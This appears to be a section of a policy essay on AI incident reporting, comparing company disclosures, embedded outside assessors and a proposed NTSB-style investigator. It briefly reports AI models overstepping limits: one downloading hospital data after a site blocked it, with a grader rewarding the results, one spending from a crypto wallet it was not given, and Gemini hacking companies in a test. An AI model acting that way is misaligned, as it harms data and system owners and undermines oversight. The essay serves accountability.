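### What reaches the public

Without a duty to publish, the public record consists of what journalists find, what volunteers submit and what companies choose to release. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor mostly collect material from journalists and volunteers. Contributing is voluntary, as Ezell and colleagues note, so entries usually lack the agent's own records. The European Commission wants its reporting to be compatible with the OECD's monitor and common format, which would make cases easier to compare but would not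 by itself make the files public.

OpenAI's disclosures are more detailed. On 16 September 2026, the company published rules for deciding what to disclose, along with six reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that it also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally. By 16 October the page held 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

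In one of the cases that OpenAI marked "critical", a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in the model's reasoning. An automated grader, another model that scored the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct, which no journalist could have discovered from outside. The grading is more important to an investigator than the download, because rewarding a break-in may teach the model to do it again.

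In another case, on 26 June, a model reasoned that the funds in a cryptocurrency wallet were "effectively abandoned" and spent money from it, although its testers had not given it the wallet. OpenAI discovered this in September. Three of the four cases it added in October had gone unnoticed until August or September.

But OpenAI picks the cases, rates their severity and decides what to leave out, including the name of the government whose hospital data its model took. FACE reports leave out names too, but the employer doesn't write them. OpenAI also stayed silent about the wiki incident on the grounds that it resembled earlier ones. That would be a poor reason for a safety investigator, who would see a repeat as evidence that the first repair failed.

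Other companies have published less readily. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Counting published cases by company would therefore make OpenAI look like the worst offender, partly because it disclosed its cases more readily. Compulsory reporting would remove this disadvantage by making every company's cases visible.

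California's approach is closer to FACE's. State law exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, which will be empty if no incident meets the threshold.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two outside research firms published their own reports on the Hugging Face break-in on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Outside investigators used to get access case by case, but in the autumn of 2026 two companies set up standing access.

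Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

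On paper, METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, because the redactions allowed at Anthropic are narrow, while OpenAI's exception for "confidential information" could cover most of what an AI company writes down. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with different methods, which are less likely to share a blind spot. The agreed scopes could matter more than either difference, because an assessor may have no right to the logs of an incident that none of the scopes covers.

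Under both arrangements, the assessors are there at the company's invitation, and a company that dislikes a report could decline to renew. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiners. FACE has the same problem of depending on consent, but here the company consents before an accident, when it doesn't yet know what it will want to hide, so refusals should be rarer than in Michigan. It would help a little with the remaining risk if assessors stated in each report how much the company cut and whether they agreed with the cuts.

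### The case for an independent investigator

*The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (Shneiderman, 2016) proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. Like FACE, the NTSB can't fine anyone, but it can compel companies to hand over records, whereas FACE depends on their consent. Not everyone who wants better AI incident reporting wants such a board, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found that existing proposals make different and even conflicting choices because they pursue different goals.

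Companies can object that an agent's records contain trade secrets and customers' private data. Aviation has faced a similar objection from pilots, who did not want cockpit recordings broadcast. US law forbids the NTSB to release the audio, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. Investigators of an AI incident could likewise read the full log on the company's premises and publish only the few passages that explain the event. METR's access at Anthropic suggests that a company can accept outsiders reading its files.

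Liability is a harder problem, because if a report can be used to win a lawsuit, the company's lawyers will advise its engineers to say as little as possible. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of suits for damages, though courts can admit its investigators' factual findings. The same rule seems sensible for AI, because shielding the underlying records would harm victims and could hide the kind of evidence that the Holbrook lawsuit brought out. Some engineers will still be cautious under this rule, because the facts that courts can admit are often what they fear.

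The objection that published findings could be misused has no real parallel in factories, where describing a gap in a robot's fence doesn't help anyone hurt a stranger. Attackers can copy a published attack on an agent the same day. For a fault like the Medicare hole, the investigator can wait to publish until the owner has fixed it. But a weakness in a model may have no quick fix and may be present in several companies' products. The investigator would then have to warn the developers privately and publish only the general kind of failure, which leaves outsiders unable to check the finding. Some secrecy is therefore unavoidable, and someone other than the company should decide how much.

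The NTSB has roughly 400 staff and costs about $140 million a year. An AI investigation body could start much smaller if it chose its cases as FACE does, but each case would be expensive because the logs can be enormous and reruns need computing time and the developer's cooperation. AI companies would also want to hire its investigators. Public funding can disappear, as happened at NIOSH, while a levy on developers would make the body depend on the industry it investigates.

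Embedded assessors are cheaper than a new body and already at work, so a new body needs to do something they can't. The clearest example is investigating incidents that span several companies. The PocketOS deletion involved a coding tool, the model inside it, a customer and whoever had issued the access token. An assessor at any one of those companies would see only part of the record and have no right to ask for the rest.
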